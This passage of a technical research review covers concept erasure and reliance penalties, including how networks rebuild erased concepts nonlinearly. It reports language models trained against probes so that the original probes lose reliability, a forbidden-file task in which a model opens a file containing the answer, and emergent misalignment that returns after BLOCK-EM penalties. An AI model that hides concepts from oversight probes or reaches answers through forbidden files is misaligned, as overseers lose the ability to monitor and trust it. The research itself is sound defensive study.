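Here b is the product of the core feature and the background. ReLU layers compute such products approximately even before training. After Fel and colleagues projected out the direction of a concept's covariance with the activations in a small untrained network, a nonlinear probe could still explain 94% to 95% of the concept's variance. Further training can strengthen such an encoding and teach later layers to use it. The DINOv2 results show that the covariance contains the background, but they don't show that the network computes exactly this product.

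### Following a concept as it moves

If a penalty always acts on the original direction, the encoder can move the concept to another direction. In the bird experiment, a fixed penalty improved worst-group accuracy, but the difference between the background means turned away from the penalised direction. The readout became insensitive to a direction that no longer contained all the information about the background.

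Re-estimating the direction keeps the penalty aimed at the concept if the updates come faster than the concept returns. With gradient × input at the last layer and a new estimate every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95% after the first update and stayed there. With 5,000 steps between estimates, the classifier's reliance on the background grew back between updates, and accuracy dropped temporarily after each one. Each new estimate also restarts the concept's return, because it again removes information that would reduce the loss.

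For projections, frequent re-estimation can give a worse result. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one ReLU block before the projection and one after it, using five random seeds. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the concept and 60.8% without it.

With the projection kept fixed, the network took at most 100 steps to rebuild a linear representation of the concept that a refitted probe could read perfectly, and the network's accuracy returned to the maximum. A new projection then lowered accuracy to between 42% and 56% during the first 1,000 steps. This is lower than the accuracy with no access to the concept, because the rebuilt direction overlapped with the core features.

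When the projection was re-estimated every 20 steps, the network eventually switched to a nonlinear encoding of the concept. A newly estimated projection then left accuracy at 78.8% to 79.0%, so it no longer had any real effect on the network's use of the concept. Just before each re-estimate, a linear probe explained only 12% to 27% of the concept's variance, while a nonlinear probe explained 95% to 96%.

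This escape requires a nonlinear layer after the projection. Without that layer, a linear readout directly followed the projection, and accuracy fell to chance. The network kept rebuilding the concept along the direction it used for the core features, and each new projection removed more of both.

A weak linear probe therefore can't show that repeated erasure has worked. Fel and colleagues recommend applying a fresh projection and comparing the network's accuracy with the best it could achieve without the concept. That best accuracy is unknown in most real tasks, though training a separate model on data that lacks the concept might give an estimate.

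### Changing reliance without losing the representation

A penalty on reliance can also remove the representation. The gradient × input penalty is small if the score ignores movement along v, but also if the activations have almost no component along v. In DINOv2, training shrank this component, and the average activations for land and water moved closer together within each class of bird. In one set of runs, the AUROC of refitted probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, so much of the information remained. Under the plain gradient penalty, the averages stayed apart. Blocking the gradient that flows through the activation's component along v prevents the gradient × input penalty from shrinking that component.

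Reliance penalties can also apply to only some inputs, which a fixed projection can't do. Fel and colleagues trained a golf ball classifier to rely on the tee when one was visible and on the ball otherwise. In images with a tee, masking the tee lowered the classifier's score by about 27%, compared with about 7% for masking the ball.

The researchers trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on 1,152 chest radiographs in which a chest drain was present exactly when the lung had collapsed. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when training on balanced data. Penalising reliance on a drain direction closed most of this gap. A language model then chose which of the image network's features looked spurious, without seeing any drain labels. Penalties on subspaces built from those features matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases. Each test group had only 25 patients,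 so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

Projection and LEACE gave similar accuracy on this task because the image network was frozen. Unlike either method, a reliance penalty leaves the frozen network's activations unchanged, so existing probes continue to work.

In language models, training against a probe often made that probe less reliable while a new probe could still detect the concept. The table gives three examples. The scores are AUROC, except for the forbidden-file task, where they are balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes).

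| What training discouraged | Original probe, before and after | Refitted linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user's false correction | 0.981 → 0.931 | 1.00 |
| Opening a forbidden file with the answer | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 → 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The method in the first row adds a gradient × input penalty during preference training. It kept the model from becoming more sycophantic while preserving nearly all the other benefits of that training. In the other two rows, the gradient passed through the probe into the activations it reads, so the model could lower the score by changing its representation. When the researchers used the score only as a reward for the text the model produced, the original probe stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 on the forbidden-file task and 0.84 to 0.86 on harmful answers. Nonlinear probes for harmful answers did only slightly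 better than refitted linear ones, so there was little sign of the nonlinear code found in the image network.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model while projecting the directions of unwanted concepts out of its activations. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), is meant to control how the model generalises to inputs unlike its training data.

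CAFT acts on the representation, but its purpose is to change later behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) contrasts it with steering, which adds the unwanted concept to the activations during training. The added component already supplies the concept, so training pushes the model less towards learning to produce it. Fel and colleagues class CAFT as concept erasure and note that it applies the same rule to every input.

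Projecting out a concept during fine-tuning can prevent new reliance on it without removing the reliance that already exists. Suppose the activations are fixed and only a linear readout trains, starting from weights (1, 0.5), where the second coordinate holds the unwanted concept. The projection sets this coordinate to zero, so its weight receives no gradient and stays at 0.5. If the researcher then lifts the projection, the model relies on the concept exactly as much as it did before fine-tuning.

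When earlier layers also train, they can rebuild the concept along directions that the projection misses. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) observed something similar with a different method in *BLOCK-EM*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0% to 40%.

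Ustaomeroglu and Qu identified 20 features at layer 20 that could both cause and suppress this behaviour, then penalised any change in them towards misalignment during further training. Unlike a projection, the penalty leaves the features in place. Across six kinds of bad advice, it reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. It gave a better trade-off between safety and task performance than the four alternatives they tested, which did not include CAFT.

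The misalignment came back with longer training. At one penalty strength, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes through the data. The misalignment also returned when the researchers froze every layer after layer 20, so it didn't require changes to those layers. Replacing layer 20's activations with the original model's for each generated token eliminated it. The misalignment was therefore already present in layer 20's activations, but along directions that the penalty didn't cover.

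A new search found other features at layer 20 that could steer the behaviour. Penalising these together with the original 20 features kept misalignment consistently lower over several passes. Penalising larger sets generally reduced misalignment further, but large enough sets tended to make the model worse at its training task.
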